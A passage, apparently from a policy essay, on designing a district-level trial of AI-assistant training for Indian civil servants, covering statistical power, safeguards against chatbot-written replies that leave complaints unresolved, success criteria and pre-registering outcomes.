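A test of this kind needs many districts. If their average times vary with a standard deviation of four days, comparing 100 districts with another 100 gives a standard error of 4 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 0.57 days. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect, which requires an effect of at least 2.8 standard errors, or about 1.6 days here, so they would probably notice a two-day improvement. With 20 districts in each group, they could reliably detect only an effect of about 3.5 days and would probably miss a two-day improvement. Adjusting for each district's earlier record would let them detect somewhat smaller effects.

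An official could use a chatbot to close a complaint quickly with a polite letter that doesn't resolve it, so the researchers should count appeals and reopened complaints as well as measuring speed. Independent readers could also mark a random sample of replies without knowing which districts had the course. To see where the training succeeded or failed, the researchers would need completion records, a short test that includes finding errors in an AI answer, and the assistant's usage records.

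There would be good evidence for the training if trained districts replied at least a day and a half faster, without more appeals or worse replies, and kept the gain for six months. If most officials finished the course and used the assistant but replies came no sooner, that would count against the course, provided the test was large enough to detect a worthwhile change. Faster replies with more appeals would also count against it. If hardly anyone used the assistant, the programme would still have failed, but the ministries would need to look at supervisors and office rules before blaming the lessons.

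Ghana's trial shows that a government can run such a trial within its normal training, using its own trainers. The Capacity Building Commission already plans to study the return on major programmes during the last phase of its new framework, and OpenAI's courses would be easy to include because officials have not yet started taking them in large numbers. Before the first district begins, Karmayogi Bharat should publish the main outcome and the smallest improvement it would count as a success. Otherwise it could measure many outcomes and report only one that happened to improve.
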